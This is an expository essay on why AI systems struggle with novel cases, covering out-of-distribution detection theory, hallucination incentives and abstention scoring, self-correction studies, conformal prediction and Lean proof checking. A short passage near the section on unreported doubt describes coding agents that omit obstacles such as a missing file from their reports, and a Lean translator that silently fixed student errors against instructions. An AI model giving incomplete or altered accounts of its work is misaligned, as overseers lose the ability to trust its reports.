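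If any combination might occur, the task is not learnable. One obstacle is overlap, where the same input can come from either source. Ruling out overlap is still not enough for most standard classifiers. Fang and colleagues proved this for families of classifiers with limited flexibility, a property that normally makes learning possible. For basic neural networks and several common confidence scores, they found that the task without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but this is of little practical help because the number of possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels has about 7,400 digits.

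These results seem too gloomy, given that detectors do reasonably well on many benchmarks. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) tries to explain the difference by separating two standards of success. Under the stricter standard, a developer can say in advance how many examples will be enough. Under the looser one, the algorithm always finishes with a good detector, but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown source. The table gives the paper's results for inputs described by several numerical measurements, where familiar and new inputs never overlap.

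| What else the developer knows | Can a program learn a good detector? | Can the developer fix the number of examples in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| A minimum distance separates familiar from new inputs | Yes | Only with a further assumption, such as a limit on how far the familiar inputs spread |
| Familiar inputs, or new ones, thin out gradually, at a known rate | Yes | Only with a further assumption, such as a limit on how far the familiar inputs spread |
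| The familiar region is convex, meaning that it has no holes or dents | No | No |
| The familiar region is convex, and inputs spread through it instead of piling up on its edge | Yes | No |

The second row has the simplest method. If every new input lies more than a known distance from the familiar region, the detector can accept anything within that distance of a training example. Each additional example enlarges the area it can safely accept. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that without any such knowledge, no method can guarantee an expected error rate below *α*(1 − *α*) when a share *α* of inputs is new. If 10% of the inputs are new, that limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error rate of a detector that never flags anything.

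Distance helps only if it reflects what matters to the answer. The two versions of the young man's chest pain case are close by most measures but need different diagnoses. Fang and colleagues describe the theory of such near cases as an open question. Garov and Chaudhuri have positive results for near cases, but each requires a further assumption, either that familiar or new inputs thin out gradually, or that the familiar region is convex and inputs spread through it. Legal cases need not meet either condition. German tenants did not gradually stop objecting to terminations as January 1, 2025 approached, and exceptions can leave holes in the area that a rule covers.

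A guarantee for arbitrary new cases exists if the system may abstain. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) explains that no method can guarantee accuracy on every possible new source if it has to answer every case. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) gave the system a batch of new cases without their answers, and assumed that the true rule belongs to a known family of limited flexibility. Their method first trains a classifier on the old cases. It then searches the family for other rules that agree with the classifier on the old cases but disagree with it on many of the new ones, and abstains where they disagree.

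With enough data, the method gives few wrong answers on new cases and rarely abstains on familiar ones. Halving the guaranteed error takes about four times as much data, versus about twice as much in ordinary learning. The method is perhaps the best formal answer to the pessimistic view, because it flags uncertainty about where a pattern ends. When several rules fit the past cases but give different answers on a new one, the past cases do not settle which answer is right.

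Looking at new cases together also reveals patterns that a single case does not. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 that later receives scans from patients with COVID-19. Each scan might pass as normal, but a dense cluster of similar scans would look suspicious. Even if the system has already processed the scans, flagging the group could help doctors recognize a new disease.

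The guarantee sets no fixed limit on how many new cases the system can abstain on, so a system that meets entirely unfamiliar material might abstain on all of it. The assumption of limited flexibility fails for Gold's class, where some candidate always excludes the next number, so the method would have to abstain on everything new. The guarantee also assumes that the correct rule stays the same between training and use. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a change in the law can break this assumption.

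### Why training may discard the evidence of novelty

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs to neural networks usually measure distance in the network's internal representation, but training shapes that representation to tell the known categories apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it was 95% accurate on those three categories. Distance barely separated dogs from the familiar images (AUROC 0.537), because the network had never had to tell dogs from cats and its internal features for the two overlapped almost completely.

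A better distance measure might have separated familiar images from new ones more accurately using the same features. To find out how much more accurately, Li and colleagues trained what they called an oracle for each of four networks that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each oracle was a linear classifier that used its network's features and, unlike any real detector, trained on labelled examples of both familiar and new images. It still could not separate the two cleanly on the harder sets of new images. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible for every method based on those features. That slightly overstates the result, because a more flexible classifier might find distinctions that a linear one misses. But a practical detector has a much harder task than the oracle, because it has to work without those labels.

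Much of the difficulty is knowing which features to use. When Li and colleagues kept only the features that best separated one set of new images from the familiar ones, the AUROC of the distance measure rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that worked best for one set made detection worse on others, so a developer would have to know in advance what kind of novelty to expect.

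Labelled examples of novelty had the same weakness. In another test, a network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third category, "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in "other", since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The theory guarantees that labelled mistakes are enough once they cover everything, but this small experiment suggests that before then they help mainly with cases that resemble the labelled ones.

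Training a network to be uncertain about a broad collection of unusual images improved detection on most benchmarks, but it also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered form, such as noisy pictures. For a precedent-trained system, this would mean losing correct answers to reworded old questions in order to catch some that are really new.

Training on more cases of familiar kinds does not necessarily help either. Some methods try to detect unfamiliar inputs by measuring uncertainty about the model's parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, and in one of Li and colleagues' tests detection got worse as a result. A model trained on a million precedents may identify with high confidence which known category fits a case best, but the extra precedents may contain no information about whether any known category fits.

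The same pattern appeared with text. Li and colleagues tested a language model that was 96% accurate at judging whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. They set an alarm to stay silent on 95% of familiar examples, and it also stayed silent on more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets. But one of these datasets poses the same task with different sentences, so the model may have answered many of its examples correctly, and silence on those would not be a miss.

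### How far the worst-case results apply

Critics object that worst-case theorems reveal little about the cases people actually bring to a system. The clearest exchange concerns a related theorem. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) proved that no language model a computer can run will reproduce every computable function without error, whatever its design or training data. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accepted this and proved a slightly stronger version, in which every model errs on infinitely many inputs. They then proved that the probability of an error can still be made as small as desired, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be.

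Both results can be true because an infinite set of inputs can be extremely improbable. There are infinitely many possible questions of more than a million words, for example, but hardly anyone asks one. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that models' failures in practice come from the data or the algorithm, and that this type of theorem cannot explain them.

Their reply is weaker against the argument about precedent. Their proof assumes that the training data is representative of the questions the model will receive, and they explicitly exclude situations where the two differ, which is where novel cases arise. The theorem on detection also doesn't depend entirely on a hostile choice of examples, since Karbasi and colleagues report that their results also hold for examples drawn at random.

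A better objection is that real rules rarely end at arbitrary points, whereas Gold's class is difficult to learn because every finite set remains a candidate. Doctors do not worry, for example, that a safe dose will stop being safe at the four-thousandth patient. A model trained on a wide range of text can learn where rules of a given kind tend to end. Its training text also contains labelled mistakes, such as appeal judgments, published corrections and textbook chapters on common misdiagnoses. The assumption that a system learns only from correct examples therefore only loosely fits modern language models, and the theorem does not rule out useful flagging of possible errors in everyday work.

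Li and colleagues found that image classifiers, too, were better at separating new images from familiar ones when they were larger and trained on more varied data, but the improvement was slow. For the largest model they tested, trained on internet-scale data, the oracle still had an error of more than 5% on a hard set of new images, and the best practical methods did clearly worse. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed on benchmarks because the test data happens to have convenient properties, such as a clear gap between familiar and new images. If so, good benchmark results are weak evidence about cases that lack such a gap.

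The argument still holds when a rule stops applying at a point that nothing in the training data indicates. A model could learn from past legislation that statutes change on fixed dates, and treat any recent date as a reason for caution. That would be sensible, but the model would then flag every recent case, including the many to which the old rule still applies.

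## The view that models are rewarded for guessing

Most tests score "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer, so a model that flagged every recent case as uncertain would lose marks it could have gained by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that much confident error persists for this reason. On their view, a model often has grounds for doubt, but developers train and compare models in ways that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. If they are right, better scoring could prevent many errors without any new method of detecting them.

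In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A measure such as semantic entropy would probably have flagged answers that varied this much, but each response gave a specific date without hedging.

### How pretraining produces wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues first explain why a model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. They compare producing statements with judging them. In the judging task, half the statements come from the training text and are valid, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can act as the judge. A program labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. They proved that the share of errors in what the model produces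 is at least

2 × (the model's error rate as a judge) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements, which is usually far smaller than |*E*|. The last term, *δ*, is a simple measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid with those statements' share of real text.

The proof considers the two ways the judge can be wrong. If the judge accepts an error, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model will sometimes produce it. Suppose instead that the judge rejects valid statements that make up 10% of real text. A calibrated model then puts 10% of its probability on statements the judge rejects. Valid statements are scarce and each rejected one has a tiny probability, so most of that 10% is on errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the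 judging task.

If the model has no information about a person's birthday, it gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. Of those dates, 364 are wrong. The probability is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The judge is therefore wrong on half of the judging task, and the formula gives the model an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365.

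Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner could avoid errors because it chose which true statements to produce, but a pretrained model has to match the whole range of its training text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program also never errs if it answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know". They conclude that hallucinations, which they define as plausible falsehoods, are inevitable only for models that have had no training after pretraining.

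The theorem is also compatible with the optimistic view. A model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 will get birthdays wrong, but those probabilities show that it is guessing.

### What facts seen only once reveal

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues could estimate the error rate from the training data. They assume that each question has one right answer, which can be written in only one way and is chosen at random, independently of the other answers. They also assume that the training data contains no errors and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Birthdays fit these assumptions reasonably well, since nobody can work out one person's birthday from another's.

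Under these assumptions, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The model may have memorized the birthdays it saw once, so its errors need not fall on those. Alan Turing devised a method that uses the number of things seen once to estimate how often something new will turn up. Many facts seen only once suggest many more that the model never saw, and it can only guess at those.

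The full bound includes corrections. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than

*s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the share of facts seen once, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. With *s* at 20%, *m* at 364 and perfect calibration, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, and 100 million guarantee about 18%.

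Some of what lawyers and doctors look up is arbitrary in this sense, such as the docket number of a ruling. Legal and medical judgments, by contrast, follow patterns, which may mislead in a novel case. Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar questions as a separate cause of error and expect even higher error rates when their assumption about where questions come from fails.

An earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, fits novel cases even less well. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the 2024 version has no separate notion of truth and defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents can contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. A correct answer to a case unlike any on record could therefore count as a hallucination. The 2025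 version avoids this by defining valid statements separately from the training text.

### Why later training leaves the guesses in place

After pretraining, developers could train a model to abstain when it is uncertain, but the usual scoring discourages this. A right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, which is more than the 0 for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues proved that, under such scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, however uncertain the model is. A model that always guesses will therefore rank higher than an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain.

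"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. Letting a model search for documents reduces errors but doesn't change the incentive, since guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when the search fails.

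This establishes that the incentive exists, but not how much of models' behavior it explains. Kalai and colleagues did not retrain a model under different scoring to see whether it would guess less. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for general readers, accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The effect would have to come through developers, who adjust their models to do well on these tests. This explanation fits the finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that reinforcement learning damages calibration, though other features of the training could also be responsible.

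### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being right, and a wrong answer costs *k* points. Answering has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), and abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when *p* exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). To place that break-even point at a chosen threshold *t*, the examiner sets *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*). At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. (The paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.)

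| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual scoring) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

C. K. Chow derived the same kind of rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters and could reject unclear ones. In a better-known 1970 paper, Chow worked out how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more characters. If a correct reading carries no penalty, the machine should reject a character when the chance of error exceeds the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error. In a hospital, for example, the penalty might be 1 for referring a scan to a specialist and 10 for a wrong diagnosis. The system should then refer every scan with more than a 10% chance of error. The last row of the table sets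 the same threshold, because abstaining there scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 10 points less.

Under Chow's rule, the penalties for errors and abstentions come from the application. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for a general test, so they would let the examiner choose a confidence threshold, even an arbitrary one, as long as the instructions state it. Otherwise, a model that often abstains could score higher or lower than one that rarely does, depending on a penalty that neither was given. With a stated threshold, one model can be the best at every threshold by answering exactly when its confidence is high enough. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration, and an examiner can check for it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at several thresholds. They want to add such penalties to the benchmarks on which developers already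 compete, because an extra test of honesty would count for little beside many tests of accuracy.

### Knowledge and abstention on a current test

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, does penalize errors. Its 6,000 difficult questions cover 42 topics in six fields, including law and health. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The net score runs from −100 to 100. The firm also reports what it calls the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

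When the test came out in November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero. The accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, each got 39% of the questions right but differed in how often they abstained. The hallucination rate was 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5, which works out to about 39 and 49 wrong answers per 100 questions.

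The same split appears among the models of December 2026. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 had both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The gap means that it answered about 12 questions in 100 wrongly, which is about 57% of the questions it did not get right. Because the scores are rounded, the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was about 4%. A far smaller model, LFM3-1.7B, had a rate of 8%, so a low rate does not require wide knowledge.

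Some answers credited to Fable may come from another model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in its main set of tests, a safety mechanism passed about 8% of the earlier Fable 5's tasks to Claude Opus 4.8. The scores for Fable 5.2 also allow for such a fallback.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. A model that refused every question would score 0%, the best possible rate. A model with a well-founded confidence of 80% in every answer should answer everything under this scoring. Out of 100 questions, it would get 80 right and 20 wrong, for a net score of 60, but its hallucination rate would be 100%. The rates for Fable and Gemini also cover different sets of questions, because each model is judged only on those it did not get right. Still, a gap as large as the one between 57% and 4% is hard to explain unless the models differ in how readily they abstain.

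Which model is preferable depends on how serious an error is. Excluding partial answers, about 13% of the answers Fable 5.2 gave were wrong. With a penalty of 3 instead of 1, the same answers would score about 43. With a penalty of 9, they would score about −29, which is lower than the score of a model that refused every question. Fable might abstain more often if the instructions stated the higher penalty.

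Models also do not necessarily become more cautious as they learn more. In Artificial Analysis's 2025 results, Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, with Claude 4.1 Opus at 48%. On the same version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 72.6% for Fable 5.1. Part of the increase may be because better models leave only the harder questions unanswered. Fable 5.1 got 1.8 more questions in 100 right than Fable 5 and, by calculation, 1.8 more wrong, so their net scores were level. Answering extra questions at 50% confidence would have had the same effect.

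### Doubt that a model has but does not report

An agent may also leave out a problem it ran into. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported in November 2026 that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

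The instruction helped, which suggests that the models had the information but did not report it unprompted, as the incentive view would predict. The result does not show why the omissions became more common, though training that rewards work that looks finished is one possible cause. In legal research, an agent might similarly fail to open a statute, write a memo from memory, and not mention the failure. A supervisor could discover this from a log of the files the agent opened, but a mistaken belief about what the statute requires may leave no such trace.

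Penalties can only make a model express doubt that it already has. Suppose a model has learned the old German rule and is 95% confident that a tenant's emailed objection is invalid. With a threshold of 90%, the model expects to gain half a point on average by answering, so it answers and loses 9 points. A threshold of 99% would prevent this error, but it would also suppress every correct answer that the model gives with the same 95% confidence. Even an ideal scoring rule can therefore fail to remove errors that a model repeats with high confidence on every attempt.

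A defender of the view could reply that penalties during training would change the model's confidence itself. If graders marked many such answers wrong, the model should become less sure of them. Xie and colleagues did improve a small model's calibration by training it further. But that training needs graded examples, which do not yet exist for the first cases under a new rule.

Raising the stated penalty could help separate guesses from confident errors. If a wrong answer changes to "I don't know" when the threshold rises from 50% to 90%, the model had some uncertainty that it could act on. If the answer stays the same, the model is either confident or ignoring the instruction. Offering a way to abstain without changing the penalty is less informative. Prior and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5.1 a fixed sentence to use for abstaining, but it never used it. The model may have been confident in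 its answers, or it may have been uncertain and answered anyway.

*AA-Omniscience* measures novelty only indirectly, because its questions test recall of settled facts. A low hallucination rate shows that a model declines to answer when it lacks a fact. The altered case of the young man with chest pain requires a model to recognize that one line in his history makes the familiar diagnosis wrong, which takes no obscure knowledge. A model could decline every question about an obscure ruling or a rare drug and still confidently misdiagnose him with a collapsed lung.

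## The view that confidence needs a check from outside the model

On this view, catching a model's confident errors requires testing its answers against something other than its own beliefs. The model's assessment of itself is trustworthy only if outside tests support it. These tests may use known outcomes, a program's actual output or a proof that a machine can check.

### What happened when models reviewed their own answers

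In 2023, many researchers hoped that a model could fix its mistakes by rereading its work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this on leading models of the time. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again using the review. It could do this twice. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

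| Model and task | First answer | After two reviews without help | With an answer key to end the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

For the last column, the researchers stopped the process as soon as the model's answer matched the answer key. This prevents the model from changing a right answer, and on a multiple-choice question, it also rules out one option each time an answer is wrong. Earlier studies had reported large gains with this method. When the researchers removed the key, the model alone determined whether to keep its answer, and accuracy fell in every row.

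On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. In one example, it correctly worked out that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When asked to find problems with this answer, it reported a mistake that did not exist. That prompt may have encouraged the error, but GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy also fell with a neutral prompt, which told it that its answer could be right or wrong.

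Debate between copies of a model did not make up for the lack of outside feedback. Three copies of GPT-3.5 produced nine responses over two rounds of debate and scored 83% on the maths problems, while a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88%. Feedback from a person made a larger difference in one comparison from the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), where GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems was 33% when it repaired its code with its own feedback and 53% with a person's.

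Models have changed since then. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of their responses, compared with 3% to 15% for comparison models. Developers can also train models to correct themselves. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a small model trained to judge its own solutions became much better at recovering from faulty reasoning earlier in an answer.

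Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, ran a similar experiment on five newer models, and this time review usually helped. It helped most with logic puzzles that require finding true-or-false values to satisfy a list of conditions. These puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check, and review eliminated about two thirds of the errors. On very difficult expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed a wrong answer to a right one 10.6% of the time and did the reverse 9.3% of the time.

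Huang and colleagues' 2023 conclusion therefore no longer holds in general. But the gains were largest where a model could test its answer against explicit conditions, which do not depend on the model's own judgment.

Some reported gains may not be corrections. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, point out that a grading program marks a response wrong if it cannot find the answer in the text. If a model runs out of space on its first attempt and states its answer clearly on the second, its score can rise even if its answer has not changed. In a small test of two large models, there were apparent gains of up to 27.5 percentage points, but no net improvement among answers that the program could read both times.

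### Conformal prediction

Known outcomes are another outside check. Kadavath and colleagues could call P(True) calibrated only because they had compared it with an answer key. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik introduced conformal prediction in 1998. It uses this kind of comparison to produce a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to miss the right one no more often than the user allows.

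Suppose a hospital accepts a 10% error rate and has 99 past cases with confirmed diagnoses that the model did not see in training. The simplest version of the method has three steps:

1. Give each past case a score for how badly the model did on it. A common choice is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the confirmed diagnosis.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. With *n* cases and an error target of *α*, the position is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9.
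3. For a new patient, score every possible diagnosis in the same way and output all those at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A set with several diagnoses indicates doubt.

The set contains the right diagnosis with a probability of at least 90%, assuming that the 100 cases (the new one and the 99 old ones) were equally likely to arrive in any order. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. It makes the new case's score equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, apart from ties, and the set contains the right diagnosis whenever that rank is 90 or lower. The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, though a poor model produces larger sets.

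A novel case breaks the assumption. Suppose a model predicts rulings on tenants' objections, and its 99 past cases are all German and from before 2025. The model gave the correct outcome a high probability in nearly all of them, so the cut-off is low, perhaps 0.2. In February 2025 a tenant objects by email, and the model gives "invalid" a probability of 95% and "valid" 5%. The right answer is "valid", but its score of 0.95 is far above the cut-off, so the set contains only "invalid". If the model responds this way to every emailed objection, the error rate for these cases is 100%, and the procedure gives no warning.

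When no answer meets the cut-off, the set is empty, which suggests that the case is unlike the old ones. Security researchers have used similar signals to spot unfamiliar malware. But with this score, the warning appears only if the model spreads its probability over several answers, so, like semantic entropy, it misses errors that the model makes with confidence.

Weighted versions can restore the guarantee after some shifts. If the share of patients over 80 doubles, each past patient over 80 counts twice as much in setting the cut-off. This works only if the developer knows how common each kind of case is in the new source relative to the old one, and the right answer to any given case has stayed the same. The new case also gets a weight. If the 99 old cases each have a weight of 1 and the new one has a weight above 11, the method outputs every possible answer.

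Weighting does little to help the German tenant. If the program's input leaves out the date, objections may look the same in 2025 as in 2024, in which case every weight is 1 and the result doesn't change. If the input includes the date, no past case can have a 2025 date, so the method outputs both "valid" and "invalid" for every new objection.

Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average across all cases. If one case in ten depends on an exception, a system could cover every ordinary case, miss every exception and still reach 90%. A developer can set a separate cut-off for each group of cases, but each group then needs its own past cases with known answers. At a 10% error rate, a group with fewer than nine such cases has no usable cut-off, so the method has to output every possible answer. The same happens with the first case of a new kind, because its group has no past cases.

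### Checks that do not depend on familiarity

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of an argument written in a formal language. It applies fixed rules of logic rather than comparing the argument with earlier proofs, so it checks a new argument as strictly as a familiar one. Much recent work with AI uses a proof assistant called Lean.

Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gave language models 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, already translated into Lean, and asked them to prove or disprove each one. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 with a spending limit of $50 per conjecture. There was no answer key, and the model's confidence did not affect the result. A model that overestimates what it can prove wastes only time and money, because a failed proof does not pass Lean's check.

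Proof checkers can have faults too. A July 2026 update to Lean fixed a bug that would have let a malicious program get any false statement accepted. Using a second, independent checker reduces this risk. When Adamczewski used one, it confirmed Claude's results on all but five conjectures, whose Lean versions had an unusual defect.

Software tests also check an answer without relying on the model. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so code that only looks right can fail. Huang and colleagues recommend this feedback where the problem description clearly specifies what the program should do. But a test covers only the chosen inputs, and its expected results may be out of date. For example, a program that sorts tenants' objections will pass tests from 2024 even if it rejects every email.

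### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a calculus theorem, which says that a continuous function on a certain kind of set reaches a highest value. One faulty translation omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, which makes the statement false and therefore impossible to prove. Another states that for every point in the set, some point has a value at least as high. This is trivially true because the point itself qualifies, so Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

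Other mistranslations are harder to see. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a statement about sets of matrices that are closed under multiplication and inverses. If such a set is not empty and every matrix in it is invertible, it must contain the identity matrix. The translation left out the requirement that the matrices be invertible. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets the translated conditions but lacks the identity. One of three human reviewers gave this translation full marks.

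The same team gave 227 university-level statements to an agent built on GPT-5.2. Lean accepted 87% of the translations as well formed, but human reviewers found that at least 24% of the statements had a translation that was well formed and wrong. Lean's error messages contributed to the problem, possibly because an agent that revises until the messages stop can change the original meaning. With access to the messages, the model produced 203 well-formed translations, up from 54. Two AI judges accepted 127 of the 203 as faithful, up from 45, and rejected 76, up from 9.

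Newer models seem to do much better. Lean accepted 94% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and 96% of those by Claude Opus 5.5. An AI judge rejected 54 of them, but other models reviewed those 54 more closely and found real errors in only 4. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, so the full error rate is unknown.

Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, found that an AI's own review could miss false statements. They spent about 500 hours supervising Claude Opus 4.5 as it wrote 30,000 lines of Lean on statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well programs learn from samples. Three false target statements survived several rounds of the AI's review:

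- One assumed that the number of balls needed to cover a set does not grow too fast as the balls get smaller. The stated conditions did not ensure this.
- Another claimed that at least one of two conditions always holds, although both fail for some values.
- A third used the area of a rectangle as an upper limit on the area under a curve, which can fail if the curve both rises and falls.

The agent could not finish the proofs because the statements were false. It kept reporting the proofs as incomplete and proposing ever larger rewrites, but did not identify the statements as the problem. People found the errors by constructing counterexamples. Lean had blocked the false results, but it would have accepted a trivially true statement like the one in the calculus example. Zhang, Lee and Liu recommend that people review each target statement before an agent tries to prove it, and again if the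 agent keeps getting stuck.

A translator may also fix errors that the check is meant to catch. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, it had silently fixed a small error because Lean would not accept the step as written, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning.

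Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, got a similar result from GPT-6 Astra. They gave it a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², but their proof used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof with the right factors. Lean's check confirmed the theorem but gave no evidence for the argument they had supplied.

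Bastounis and colleagues found comparable differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. In one step, the written proof needs four extra derivatives to control a quantity, while the closest Lean version needs five. They claim only that the Lean proof does not verify all of the written proof's reasoning, not that the written proof is wrong. The difference matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reasoning, as courts do with earlier judgments, but hardly to someone who needs only the result.

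They also proved that no program can reliably tell, for every mathematical text, whether a faithful translation exists. One of their examples defines a number as the smallest *n* for which a certain equation has no solution. If the equation always has a solution, no such number exists. A translation can still use a Lean function that returns 0 in that case, and Lean then accepts the calculations that follow. The proof covers the worst case and gives no error rate for ordinary texts.

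Large projects have run into trouble, however. Bastounis and colleagues report that in spring 2026 Meta announced translations of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and that other AI systems did most of the checks for faithfulness. The company's figure for one book was 56% of the target statements. A Lean user who examined that book could not find a statement without a fatal error.

In law, the corresponding risk is a valid argument from an outdated premise. A program could correctly derive from the old German rule that a tenant's email is invalid, and every step would pass a proof checker.

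### Questions that have no checker

Many new questions in law, medicine and ethics have no answer key, and no program can check a proposed answer. Huang and colleagues themselves wrote in 2023 that good outside feedback is often unavailable. Self-review may not be an adequate substitute. Stav and colleagues tested models on a varied set of reasoning tasks and found that self-review helped more when answers were easier to verify. It helped little or not at all on tasks that were neither easy to verify nor demanding in their reasoning, such as recommending a film.

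This objection is weakest in medicine, where a physical test can often show whether a diagnosis is right. A scan can distinguish a collapsed lung from a clot regardless of the model's prediction. But someone has to order the right scan, and a doctor may see no reason to if the model reports high confidence in the familiar diagnosis.

In law, a program can check whether a cited provision was in force on the relevant date. That would have exposed the outdated tenancy rule, but the program cannot check whether a court should extend an old principle to a new type of contract. A later ruling may settle that question, but it comes after the lawyer has given advice, and it partly creates the answer. In ethics, people may not even agree on what would count as a test.

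A defender of outside checks can accept all of this and still argue that a model's confidence does not become more trustworthy just because no test is available. A program can at least check the dates, doses and quotations in an answer, though passing those checks may make the judgments in the rest of the answer look safer than they are. Zhang and colleagues note that different models tend to make related errors, so a second language model is only a partly independent check.

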